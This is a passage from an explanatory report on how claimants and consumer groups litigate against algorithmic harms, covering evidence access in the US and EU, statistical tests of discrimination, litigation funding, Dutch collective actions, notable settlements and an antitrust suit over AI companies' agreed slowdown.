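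The right to an explanation under Article 15 is only certain to apply when a decision is fully automated, so an employer or lender may try to avoid it by saying that a human made the final choice. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made that decision. But it depends on the Act's postponed high-risk rules, so people probably can't use it before December 2027.

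Claimants can currently use an access request to prepare a lawsuit. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023 in the case of a patient who wanted his dental records for a claim against his dentist (C-307/22). In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Depending on how courts interpret "abuse", this change could deprive European claimants of their cheapest source of evidence.

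The United States has no equivalent general right. Federal credit law entitles a rejected tenant or borrower to see much of the file behind a report, but not how the score works. California comes closest to the European model. From 1 January 2027, its privacy rules will let people ask how a company used automated technology in an important decision about them, such as one about a job or loan, if the technology largely replaced human judgment.

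### What is available at each stage

| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | The claimant's own records; credit files; published bias audits in New York City; explanations in California from 2027 | Personal data and an explanation of automated decisions under the GDPR; explanations under the AI Act, probably from December 2027 |
| After filing | Usually little until the complaint survives dismissal; then documents, logs, depositions and sometimes source code, mostly under a protective order | Court orders under Article 18 for qualified entities, and under Article 9 for people injured by newer products; otherwise whatever national law allows |
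| At trial | Witnesses and documents, mostly in public; possible penalties for destroying evidence | The evidence already disclosed; presumptions in product cases; possible fines for withholding evidence from a qualified entity |

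## Can claimants analyse the evidence well enough to prove a case?

The publishers suing OpenAI eventually received 20 million ChatGPT conversations. One person reading a conversation a minute would need more than 160 working years to get through them. The publishers' experts therefore had to decide what to look for, write programs to find and count it, and be ready to convince a judge that the count was right.

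These tasks take three different abilities. Someone must frame a technical question whose answer matters in law, which is mostly a lawyer's job. A statistician or engineer must run the analysis, and an expert must defend it against the other side's experts. An association with excellent data scientists can still lose if they measure something that doesn't bear on the legal claim.

### Asking a question that a court can decide

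German journalists tested hiring software that scored video interviews for traits such as conscientiousness. Metcalf and colleagues recount that adding a bookcase to the background changed the scores significantly. This is good evidence that the software was unreliable, but it would not help a rejected applicant much in an American court. Discrimination law there generally lets employers use unreliable methods to choose people, as long as the methods don't disadvantage a protected group. A more useful test would check whether the software gave lower scores to a protected group, such as disabled applicants.

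When Australia's competition regulator sued the hotel comparison site Trivago, it could test a specific promise instead of having to show that the ranking algorithm was unfair in general. Trivago had told customers that it would help them find the best price, so the regulator checked how often the top offer was not the cheapest. This was the case for about two-thirds of listings, and in 2020 a court ruled that Trivago had misled its customers.

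Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed twenty Australian litigators, advocates and scholars about cases over automated decisions for *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*. Min Guo, a barrister who had worked on the Robodebt class action over unlawful welfare debts, described such work as "retrofitting" old laws to new problems. Another litigator said it was easier to prove that a hospital had been negligent than that it had been racist, even if prejudice had caused the negligence. A negligence claim requires less proof because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking. The patients in the UnitedHealth case likewise avoided an argument over the software's accuracy by suing for breach of contract.

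### Why bias may be easier to prove in an algorithm than in a manager

Kim and Eisler argue that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove, at least in disparate impact cases, whereas many legal scholars think they make it harder. Under the main US employment discrimination statute, a disparate impact case has up to three steps. The claimants must first show that a particular practice produces a disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for its business. If it succeeds, the claimants can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have done less harm.

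Human managers make every step difficult, because nobody can rerun a manager's decision with one detail changed or say exactly which habit of mind caused it. Kim and Eisler think three properties of algorithms solve this:

- **Consistency.** An algorithm applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to everyone. A manager's view of a CV can depend on the time of day.
- **Replicability.** As well as rerunning the algorithm on altered applications, an expert can remove a suspect feature, retrain the model and measure whether the disparity shrinks.
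- **Flatness.** An algorithm is one fixed process, without a manager's mixture of motives, moods and office culture. It is therefore easy to identify as the "particular practice" that the statute requires.

Kim and Eisler argue that claimants can take the first step in a case despite the usual objection that AI is a black box, because that step concerns only results. An expert can run the model on a set of applicants, sort the results by group and test the difference. The employer then has to justify a model that it may not understand. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Burrows sees this as a danger to workers, while Kim and Eisler see it as a weakness in the employer's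 defence. Both can be right, but the weakness helps only claimants who have already proved a disparity.

The argument is weaker for age than for race or sex. Under the separate statute on age discrimination, an employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and claimants can't win by proposing a better alternative. Kim and Eisler also acknowledge that correcting a racial disparity may require designers to take race into account, which the Supreme Court increasingly restricts. In June 2026, the Justice Department's legal advisers questioned whether disparate-impact liability in employment is constitutional. Their memo guides the executive branch but doesn't bind judges.

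### Twelve per cent against eighteen

Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants. It advances 120 of the older ones (12%) and 180 of the younger ones (18%). An expert would usually report two measures.

The simpler one is the ratio of the two rates, 12 divided by 18, or 0.67. Under a federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a substantial disparity. Here the older applicants' rate is only two-thirds of the younger ones'. (The guideline was written for race, sex and ethnic origin, so in an age case it is only a yardstick.)

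The ratio ignores luck. Even if age made no difference, two groups of 1,000 would rarely have identical rates. The overall rate is 15%, and with groups of this size chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.6 percentage points. The actual gap is 6 points. The z-score is the actual gap divided by the typical chance gap:

z = (0.18 − 0.12) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 3.8

A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 6,000. Experts commonly call a result statistically significant if z is above 1.96, which corresponds to a one-in-20 chance.

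With only 100 applicants in each group and the same rates, the ratio is still 0.67. But the gap that chance typically produces grows to about 5 percentage points, and z falls to 1.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap nearly one time in four, so the result is not statistically significant.

| Applicants in each group | Older who advance | Younger who advance | Ratio | z-score |
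|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 18% | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 18% | 0.67 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 17.5% | 18% | 0.97 | 2.9 |

The last row has the opposite problem. The sample is so large that even a half-point difference is statistically significant, though few people would call it serious discrimination. American courts generally want both statistical and practical significance, as Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) explain in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*. They also criticise computer scientists for treating the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC itself has called "merely a rule of thumb", as if it were the legal test.

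The commission now wants to abolish the guidelines that contain the rule. According to National Law Review, its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and no final rule appears to have followed. Claimants would lose a familiar benchmark, but they could still use the ratio, and the z-score doesn't depend on the guidelines.

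The first two rows show why pooled records matter. At these rates, claimants need roughly 270 people in each group for a statistically significant result. An employer with 100 people in each group has too few, but ten such employers have enough between them if they use the same tool. The company that runs the tool may be the only one with all the records.

### Randomness, updates and customers' settings

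The same numbers help to test Kim and Eisler's argument on less tidy systems. Randomness is the smallest problem. Kim and Eisler answer that a language model's varying scores come from a fixed distribution, so the pattern across many applicants remains stable. That is right for groups, but an individual claimant is worse off, because a rejected applicant might have passed on a second try with the same CV.

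Updates are harder to deal with, because a model is a fixed process only until the developer changes it. Suppose the biased version in the example ran for three months, and for the rest of the year the tool advanced 18% of both groups. If 1,000 people from each group applied evenly over the year, the older applicants' annual rate would be 16.5%. The ratio would be 0.92 and the z-score only 0.9, so an expert with only annual totals would probably find nothing wrong. The expert therefore needs records showing which version scored each application. Even then, the three biased months cover only 250 people in each group, and the z-score is 1.9, just short of the usual threshold.

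Customers' settings can make a fair tool look biased. In the next table, two employers use the same tool, and each employer advances older and younger applicants at the same rate.

| | Older applicants who advance | Younger applicants who advance |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A, which advances 30% | 75 of 250 | 150 of 500 |
| Employer B, which advances 6% | 45 of 750 | 30 of 500 |
| Both together | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

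The same totals gave a z-score of 3.8, yet neither employer treats the two groups differently. The gap arises because more of the older applicants applied to the employer that rejects nearly everyone. An expert can avoid this mistake by comparing the groups within each employer and then combining the results, but only if the records identify the employer. Pooling within the right categories strengthens a case, but the defendant's expert can easily attack a result that pools everything.

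Kim and Eisler rely on the preliminary ruling in the Workday case, which described the screening as a "unified policy". Their argument seems sound for one model that a company applies unchanged to everybody, but it needs more support when "the algorithm" is a set of versions and settings.

### Where research methods fail investigators

Academics have published many methods for measuring bias, but claimants struggle to use them. Chien and colleagues looked for the reasons in 15 American actions over discrimination by algorithms, including private lawsuits, regulators' cases and complaints to regulators. They searched two legal databases up to May 2025 and added web searches, because many trial-court and state records never reach the databases. They then read the public documents and found specific, recurring technical problems, though the collection is incomplete and the documents can't show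 everything that went wrong in private.

One of them concerns the search for a less discriminatory alternative. In a class action against the insurer State Farm, Black homeowners allege that its software subjected their claims to extra scrutiny. In their complaint, they ask whether an equally valid method would have done less harm. Such a method often exists in theory, because many models can predict equally well while treating groups differently. But researchers have no efficient way to find the best one. Some methods make a model fairer but less accurate, so the company can object that the alternative is worse for its business. Others search through huge numbers of models with no guarantee of finding the best compromise.

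Bias can also accumulate from one system to the next. SafeRent's tenant score used credit history, which already reflected earlier disadvantages. Researchers have mostly studied how to repair a single biased score, but an investigator may need to know how much harm the second system added to that of the first, because the answer could decide which company is liable.

Academic methods also tend to assume complete data, but investigators may get fragments of code, records from some years and no copy of the model that made the disputed decisions. Chien and colleagues use a simple illustration to show that the conclusion can change depending on which years' records survive. They want methods to reconstruct old versions of a model from code and logs, and to work out the minimum records an audit needs.

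Often the records don't say who belongs to which group. When the insurer Allstate settled a case over racial disparities in its premiums, it could not pick out the affected customers because it did not record race. The applicants suing Workday have the same difficulty with age. For race, American investigators often estimate the missing information from surnames and addresses. Suppose that 30% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The chance that the applicant is Black is then:

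(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 63%

The expert uses these probabilities to estimate each group's rate. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing adverts relies on a version of this method. Errors in the method can hide or exaggerate a disparity, and the other side's expert will challenge the estimates on that basis.

Better records would make much of this unnecessary. American mortgage lenders must report data on their decisions, including applicants' race, and borrowers suing Navy Federal Credit Union could cite research based on that public data. Kim and Eisler want employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report outcomes by group too. Their model is the annual report that larger American employers file on the race and sex of their workforce. In July, EEOC (2026) proposed ending the requirement to file those reports.

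### Defending the answer in court

An American judge decides whether an expert may testify. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider: whether the expert's method is testable and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether the field generally accepts it. Metcalf and colleagues worry that methods for evaluating algorithms are too unsettled to meet these criteria.

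This worry applies to some methods more than others. Comparing selection rates is a decades-old method, so a judge is unlikely to reject it as novel. An expert who claims to have found the part of a neural network that penalises older people would face much harder questions. Claimants therefore have good reason to prefer the simple test where it answers the legal question, even if a newer one would reveal more.

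The expert must also have studied the right system. In the case over YouTube's treatment of Black video creators, the claimants cited the AI researcher Timnit Gebru's complaints about biased filtering tools at Google, YouTube's owner. The judge would not rely on her complaints because nobody had shown that YouTube used the same tools. An expert who tests the public version of a chatbot could face the same objection if the company supplied a different version to the bank or clinic in the case.

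Even a very large group can lose a technical case. On 10 July 2026, the English High Court rejected most of the allegations in the diesel emissions claims against Mercedes, Ford, Renault and other carmakers. The motorists said the manufacturers had fitted devices that weakened the cars' emissions controls. BEUC reports that the court did not accept that the main strategy in dispute was a prohibited "defeat device", although some strategies in certain Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars could be. The case isn't about AI, but claimants in AI cases could also use measurements to prove what a system does and still lose because the judge decides that the law allows it.

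### What Australian litigators say is missing

Fraser and Stardust's interviewees were not very worried about finding experts. Lizzie O'Shea, a solicitor who chairs the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, expected that someone would have to analyse the code and explain how the discrimination came about, but did not think this would be especially difficult. (Kim and Eisler would say that an American claimant can often prove the discriminatory result without explaining how it came about.) Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, thought the legal profession as a whole had to learn more about technology.

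Their confidence is largely untested, because few cases over automated decisions had reached Australian courts. Fraser and Stardust also found their interviewees through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations. Most were lawyers, advocates or academics rather than engineers who would analyse the evidence.

The interviewees worried more about having too little evidence to analyse. Telling people that a machine made a decision about them is a start, but a lawyer needs more than that to explain to a judge what went wrong. Several interviewees wanted companies and public bodies to disclose more to journalists, researchers and advocacy groups. Kate Bower, then at the consumer organisation CHOICE, compared this to peer review, in which specialists check the work on everyone else's behalf.

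They also described a lack of shared institutions. Complaints go to separate bodies, each of which may see only a few trivial-looking errors. A common system for collecting complaints could reveal the pattern, and referral networks or a specialist digital legal centre could bring it to someone able to sue. One human rights lawyer already organises "hackathons", where lawyers and technical people work out legal theories before a suitable client appears. These improve how cases are framed with little effort, but they can't replace the months of work an expert puts into a real case.

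### Who has the technical staff?

Nobody seems to publish figures on how many engineers or statisticians work for consumer associations and claimant law firms. Kim and Eisler say that many advocacy organisations lack the technical capacity for even basic analysis of outcomes, though they cite no survey.

Claimants can hire outside experts. For a 2020 report, the Norwegian Consumer Council commissioned the security company Mnemonic to record what ten popular apps did with users' data. The council then complained about the dating app Grindr, and Norway's data protection authority fined it 65 million kroner in 2021. This worked well for a complaint to a regulator, but a lawsuit demands a longer commitment. The expert may have to answer new reports from the other side for years, while the company can use its own engineers, who already know the system.

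### How AI tools help claimants

Lawyers have used machine learning to sort documents for more than a decade, and O'Shea told Fraser and Stardust that judges now routinely approve plans for it. A lawyer marks a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns from these choices and ranks the remaining documents, so that people read only the highest-ranked ones. They then check a random sample of the discarded documents. If 3 of 1,500 sampled documents are relevant and 900,000 were discarded, the software has probably missed about 1,800 relevant documents.

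Language models can summarise testimony, translate internal messages and write the code for a statistical test, which makes a large difference to an association without a statistician. *From Big Data to Big Justice* (2026), an article highlighted by BEUC, considers how AI could help sign up consumers, analyse evidence and distribute compensation in collective cases in Czechia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia.

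These tools help most with running the analysis. Claimants using a good model may well learn that pooling the two employers in the example is a mistake, but they can't correct it if the company has withheld the employers' names. Claimants also can't simply paste confidential files into a public chatbot, because a protective order usually restricts who may receive them. Defendants can use the same tools on data they already understand.

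Expert witnesses can damage their credibility by using AI carelessly. In a case over Minnesota's law on deepfakes, a Stanford professor giving expert evidence on AI and misinformation submitted a statement with references invented by a chatbot. In January 2025 the judge excluded the statement, although the professor's expertise was not in doubt. Later that year a committee of the US federal courts proposed that machine-generated evidence offered without an expert should meet the same standard of reliability as an expert's testimony. Under such a rule, an association that used AI to find a disparity would still have to show that the method was sound.

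## Who pays for these cases, and which harms does money favour?

A statistician who studies a hiring tool for two years expects to be paid whether or not the applicants win, so someone has to fund that work long before any compensation arrives.

Suppose a company's pricing software overcharges 50,000 customers by €60 each, and recovering the money in court would cost €1.5 million. The customers have lost 50,000 × €60 = €3 million. If the case covers all of them and succeeds in full, €1.5 million is left after costs, or €30 each. If only 10% opt in, they can recover at most 5,000 × €60 = €300,000, a fifth of what the case costs, so it isn't worth bringing even though the company has done the same thing.

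Half the customers must take part for the case to break even. Transformative Private Law's *From Digital Harm to Collective Enforcement* explains that few people typically join opt-in cases, because most won't spend time on a claim this small. An opt-out rule solves that problem while the case is running, but people may still have to come forward to collect. In an English opt-out case over train fares, passengers claimed only about £216,000 of a settlement worth up to £25 million.

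These sums also hold only if the case is certain to win. If the chance of winning is one in two, the average recovery falls to €1.5 million. That is exactly the cost of the case, so a sensible investor would turn down even the opt-out version.

### Who takes the risk of losing

In the United States, the claimants' lawyers usually take the financial risk. They work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the group recovers, and earn nothing if it loses. In class actions a judge must approve the fee, which is often a quarter to a third of the amount recovered. Contingency fees let people with no savings sue a very large company, but they also lead law firms to choose cases partly by the likely payout and the chance of getting it.

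Some American statutes, including the Fair Housing Act, let a judge order a landlord or scoring company that loses to pay the claimants' lawyers. In the SafeRent case, the lawyers' fees and costs came on top of the tenants' fund. A third of that fund would have been about $390,000, little for two and a half years of work against a well-defended company. Without the prospect of separate fees, fewer firms would take discrimination cases with modest losses.

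Many European countries restrict contingency fees, and the loser normally pays at least part of the winner's costs. These rules discourage weak claims, but they can also deter an association with a strong case and a small budget. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, the organisation bears the risk of having to pay the other side's costs, and the consumers it represents normally do not.

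Third-party funders are outside investors who take on the risk of a case in return for part of the proceeds. They pay the lawyers and experts, and often also insure the organisation against the other side's costs. The next table assumes that each case costs €1.5 million and is certain to succeed, and that the funder takes a quarter of the proceeds.

| Hypothetical harm | Loss | Total | Funder's quarter |
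|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's software overcharges customers | 50,000 people, €60 each | €3 million | €750,000 |
| A large platform does the same | 5 million people, €60 each | €300 million | €75 million |
| A model wrongly stops welfare payments | 300 people, €8,000 each | €2.4 million | €600,000 |

Only the platform case would attract a funder, although each welfare claimant suffered far more. An injunction appeals to funders even less because it produces no proceeds to share.

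Public money can pay for cases like these. German consumer associations rely largely on public grants, so Verbraucherzentrale NRW could pursue a clinic's chatbot when the only money at stake was €260 in warning costs. Under the directive, member states must make sure that costs don't stop approved organisations from suing, for example through public funding or lower court fees. In 2023, a Dutch minister sent parliament a study of another option by researchers from universities in Rotterdam and Tilburg (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, 2023). They had examined a revolving fund, which would pay for collective cases and use the returns from successful ones to finance others. Such a fund could accept a lower return than an investor, but a few expensive defeats might empty it.

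### What funders may do in the EU and the UK

Article 10 of the directive restricts third-party funding of compensation claims where national law allows it. A funder must not influence decisions, including those about a settlement, in a way that harms the consumers, or finance a case against its own competitor. If judges have doubts, they can require the organisation to refuse or change the funding, and can reject its standing if necessary. The directive does not limit the funder's share.

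National rules differ so much that a case that attracts funding in one country may be impossible to fund in another. Ireland prohibits third-party funding, as Leiser notes in *From Individual Rights to Industrial Litigation*. Germany rejects a consumer group's compensation claim if the funder would receive more than 10% of the proceeds. A funder that spent €1.5 million would therefore need a total award of €15 million to recover it, not counting any costs the loser reimbursed. The Netherlands accepts commercial funding as long as the organisation keeps sufficient control of the case.

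In 2022 the European Parliament asked for EU-wide regulation that would normally leave claimants at least 60% of the proceeds. The Commission published a survey of national rules in 2025 but does not appear to have proposed a law.

British funders have had to rewrite their contracts. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *PACCAR* that an agreement giving a funder a percentage of the damages is a "damages-based agreement". Many existing contracts did not meet the rules for such agreements, which the law bans entirely in opt-out competition cases. Funders switched to charging a multiple of what they had invested, which the Court of Appeal accepted in July 2025. That December the government promised legislation to reverse the effects of *PACCAR*.

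A multiple can be a worse deal for a small group than a percentage. If a funder charged three times its €1.5 million in the pricing case, it would be owed €4.5 million, more than the customers' total losses. The Competition Appeal Tribunal can limit what funders receive from a settlement, so a funder may get less than its contract provides.

### The Dutch record: large claims and no payout

The Netherlands has both opt-out damages claims and commercial funders, so it should be a good place for members of a large group to recover small individual losses. The official evaluation, reported in *Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), examined all 95 collective actions registered under the new law between January 2020 and April 2025. The researchers also held six focus groups and surveyed lawyers, judges, defendants and interest groups.

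They found no case in which a court had set a group's damages. Of 71 full proceedings, 26 had finished, and only five of those were ordinary actions of the kind that can include damages. Two others had ended in settlements before a court ruled on admissibility. In May 2025, just after the study period, an appeal court ordered the owner of a holiday park to compensate tenants but left the amounts to later proceedings. In December 2025, Loyens & Loeff's *5 Years Of Dutch Class Actions Under The WAMCA* (2025) still reported that no case had reached the distribution of damages.

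Delay explains much of this. According to BEUC, the evaluation found that a first ruling on admissibility took 554 days on average. A funder that invested €1.5 million at the start and wants a return of 20% a year would need about €480,000 more for that wait alone. Loyens & Loeff say that, because of the delay, only cases with high potential returns remain attractive to funders.

A high potential return can make a case harder to settle. Rijnhout and colleagues heard from practitioners that some claims are too broad or expensive to settle. Defendants also have little reason to negotiate before they know whether the organisation may sue. The law adds to the delay by prescribing a fixed sequence of steps, including a wait of at least three months during which rival organisations can file claims.

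Cases with a non-commercial aim can get a lighter admissibility test if they don't seek damages. Of these non-commercial cases, 55% had finished, compared with 21% of ordinary ones. A non-profit that wants to stop a biased scoring system may therefore get a Dutch ruling sooner than a foundation seeking money for its victims. But it will need donations or grants, because a commercial funder can't earn anything from the case.

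*€80 Billion in claims, but no damage?* (2026), an article summarised by BEUC, examines the 16 collective GDPR actions brought under the law up to July 2026. Together they seek more than €80 billion. The article finds that organisations struggle to prove damage for a whole group, particularly when people say only that they lost control of their data or fear someone will misuse it. No one in any of the 16 groups appears to have received court-ordered compensation.

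CMS's *Netherlands court dismisses mass damage claims in data protection case* describes how an Amsterdam court declared such a claim inadmissible because the claimants had not provided enough evidence of a breach. Houthoff's *Multibillion-euro privacy claim off the table* describes another case, in which a foundation sought €500 or €1,500 a person for non-material harm and another €500 for material damage. Multiplying a round sum by millions of people produces a large total, but doesn't prove that any of them lost that sum.

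The difficulty may lie partly in how Dutch judges apply the rules. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Thesis award for research into stalled mass claims* describes Daan Bieshaar's comparison of the Dutch system with the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal. Both systems have similar entry requirements, but the tribunal lets claimants correct defects and allows more cases to proceed. Bieshaar wants regularly updated guidance for Dutch courts, which could save time but would not solve the problem of proving damage.

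### What three American settlements changed

American class actions do pay out, but the amount of money is a poor guide to what a settlement changes.

| Settlement | For the group | Did the practice stop? | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRent, tenant scoring | $1.175 million | Largely, for voucher holders in Massachusetts | The allegations and the terms, but not how the score performed |
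| Clearview AI, facial recognition | A 23% stake in the company | No; an earlier case had stopped most sales to private businesses | Little about the system beyond what journalists had reported |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, pirated books | $1.5 billion | The company agreed to destroy the pirated files; training on books is still lawful under the ruling | How it had acquired millions of books, and which works the deal covered |

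SafeRent paid by far the least money, but its settlement changed the disputed practice most directly. However, the documents behind the original score remain confidential.

Clearview copied billions of photographs from websites and sold a service that identifies people by their faces. It could not afford a large cash payment, so the people who sued it accepted a stake in the company then worth about $52 million, based on a $225 million valuation. The class can receive money if, for example, Clearview is sold or lists its shares. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025 over objections from more than 20 attorneys general, who said the stake's value was uncertain and the deal did too little to protect privacy.

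Under the settlement, class members gain financially if Clearview, the company that copied their photographs, does well. The settlement did not require Clearview to delete those photographs or stop selling searches to the police. A separate case by the American Civil Liberties Union, a non-profit, sought no damages and had already done more to restrict the company. In 2022 Clearview agreed to stop giving most private businesses in the United States access to its face database and not to sell to Illinois police for five years. The New York Times had exposed Clearview's business in January 2020, before either case began.

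The authors' case against Anthropic was unusually attractive to lawyers because copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work infringed, without proof of the actual loss. Across 482,000 books, that comes to at least $361 million and potentially more than $72 billion. A company facing that range has good reason to settle, even if a single author would struggle to show that a lost sale cost them more than the price of a book.

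The rule also limited who could be paid. The court said in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but the settlement covers only works that met certain conditions, including timely copyright registration. Some authors whose books were in the same files therefore get nothing. Authors could search a list to see whether the settlement covered their work, but people scored by a hiring tool have no such list, and there is usually no fixed sum for the harm.

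### A lawsuit against slowing down

Private lawsuits can also attack conduct that companies defend as necessary for safety. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow development together so that safety measures could catch up. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google's AI division publicly supported the proposal that day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in California under antitrust law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide.

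The subscribers argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they treat the leaders' public statements as the unlawful agreement. They do not object to safety work in general. According to Jacqueline So's *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (2026), they accept that each company may slow down independently, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says private deals between profit-seeking companies themselves endanger safety.

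The case for coordination is that a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. In July, senior staff at leading AI laboratories had signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but said the companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, a remark that may be awkward for OpenAI in court.

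The defendants will probably argue first that four public statements do not amount to an agreement. Companies may also lobby together for regulation without breaking antitrust law. If the claimants prove an agreement to limit progress, however, safety may be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A shared safety test that lets each company set its own pace would be easier to defend than an agreed limit on progress.

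The subscribers also have to show a loss, which looks difficult when they sued within a week of the alleged agreement. But even a tiny loss per person could be worth pursuing. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month and slower progress makes the service worth 1% less to them. Over a year they lose $2.40 each, or $120 million together, and antitrust law triples the damages to $360 million. The proposed class excludes people who don't use a chatbot but could be harmed by an unsafe one, although a ruling might affect them more than it affects the subscribers.

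Government officials can't simply call off a suit like this. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but that assurance doesn't bind private claimants. An exemption from Congress would protect future cooperation much better. No judge appears to have ruled on the slowdown case yet.

### Do lawyers chase technical breaches?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, Goldberg and Hansen argue that states should let only public officials enforce new AI laws. They accept private suits by people who have suffered an injury, but object to suits that collect a fixed penalty for every breach, because these reward lawyers for finding widespread mistakes that harmed nobody.

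The examples cited include a disability campaigner who filed more than 600 cases over hotel websites without intending to stay at the hotels, and Californian dealers who were sued for writing "APR" instead of "Annual Percentage Rate". The main example is the Illinois biometric law. After the state's highest court ruled in 2019 that claimants need not show any further injury, the number of cases rose from 9 in the previous year to 134 in the next. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential damages of $17 billion over fingerprint scans of 9,500 employees.

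The $17 billion figure shows why a company might settle even a doubtful case, but White Castle eventually settled for about $9.4 million. Goldberg and Hansen also quote a study in which claimants received an average of $506 and lawyers $11.5 million. The comparison is misleading, because it sets one person's payment against the fee for a whole group. If 50,000 people each received $506, they would get more than $25 million together. (The study came from Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by technology companies.)

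In a second, European version of the objection, Leiser argues in a paper for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership that organisations can lose before a regulator and then bring much the same complaint as a collective action, so a company might never know when a dispute is over. AI tools make repeat complaints easier by reducing the cost of finding possible breaches and drafting complaints. Hamburg's data protection authority received 4,220 complaints in 2025, up 62% in a year, and gave the public's use of AI tools as one reason.

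Both groups of objectors have ties to possible defendants. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts corporate donations. Goldberg runs the Washington office of Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies, and Hansen advises on privacy and AI there. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership belongs to the law firm Hunton, which finances it together with more than 85 member companies. These ties are a reason to check the objectors' examples, but funders and claimants' lawyers also have interests in these cases. Leiser is more moderate than Goldberg and Hansen, calling collective cases essential and seeking clearer rules on harm, more open funding and better coordination with regulators.

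Dutch figures give little support to fears of a surge in lawsuits. Rijnhout and colleagues found the average number of collective actions seemed to have fallen since the new law took effect. Deminor's *Five Years of WAMCA*, an analysis by a litigation funder, noted a significant drop in privacy cases in 2024. ECIPE's *Collective Action in the Netherlands* warns that mass litigation could reduce the value of 31 Dutch companies by €5.5 billion, but that estimate relies on American evidence and assumes rapid growth in the number of cases.

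Judges also reject weak claims. In January 2026 an Amsterdam court refused to admit a privacy case against X, partly because it combined different practices in tens of thousands of apps. Leiser reports that the judges also wanted proof that the case had real supporters, as the Dutch Supreme Court later did in the Privacy Collective case. Such checks help against careless claims, but they add to the delays that drive funders towards the largest sums.

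Another reply is that a breach that looks technical may be the only part of a harm that outsiders can prove. Without notice, people may never learn that a company has copied their faces, though a missing notice sounds trivial when a restaurant uses fingerprints to record working hours. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the same Illinois law that exposed White Castle to absurd damages.

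Legislators can distinguish between these uses without leaving enforcement entirely to officials. They can limit each person to one award, as Illinois now does, or give companies a short period to correct harmless paperwork errors. Goldberg and Hansen report that 75% of companies complied after California's attorney general sent them notices under the state's privacy law. They would go further and confine private cases to people with actual injuries under existing laws. But the 50,000 customers in the pricing example each have an actual injury of €60, and they can't recover the money unless somebody can afford to bring the case.

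## Who raises the alarm first, litigants or regulators?

An early warning matters more than a large settlement when a court can't undo the harm, as when a family loses its flat because of a wrong tenant-screening score. A court can still order a company to refund an overcharge years later.

### How to measure an early warning

A signal's lead time is the time from when it reaches the public or the authorities to when half the harm has happened. Suppose 100 tenants a month are wrongly rejected because of a faulty score, and this continues for 20 months. Half the harm has happened by the end of month 10, so a newspaper report at the end of month 3 has a lead time of seven months, while a lawsuit at the end of month 14 has a lead time of minus four months.

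Coverage is the share of harmful systems that anyone raises the alarm about. The false-alarm rate is the share of alarms about systems that turn out to be harmless.

It is hard to act early, miss few harmful products and rarely accuse innocent companies all at once. An agency that investigated every complaint would act early and miss little, but would spend much of its time on harmless products. If it waited until the statistics left no doubt, it would rarely accuse an innocent company, but harmful products would already have hurt many people.

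### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies, police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, it makes rules that help citizens and interest groups notice problems and report them. A lecture in *Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik, 2020) lists standing to challenge decisions in court among these rules, along with access to information and help with acting as a group.

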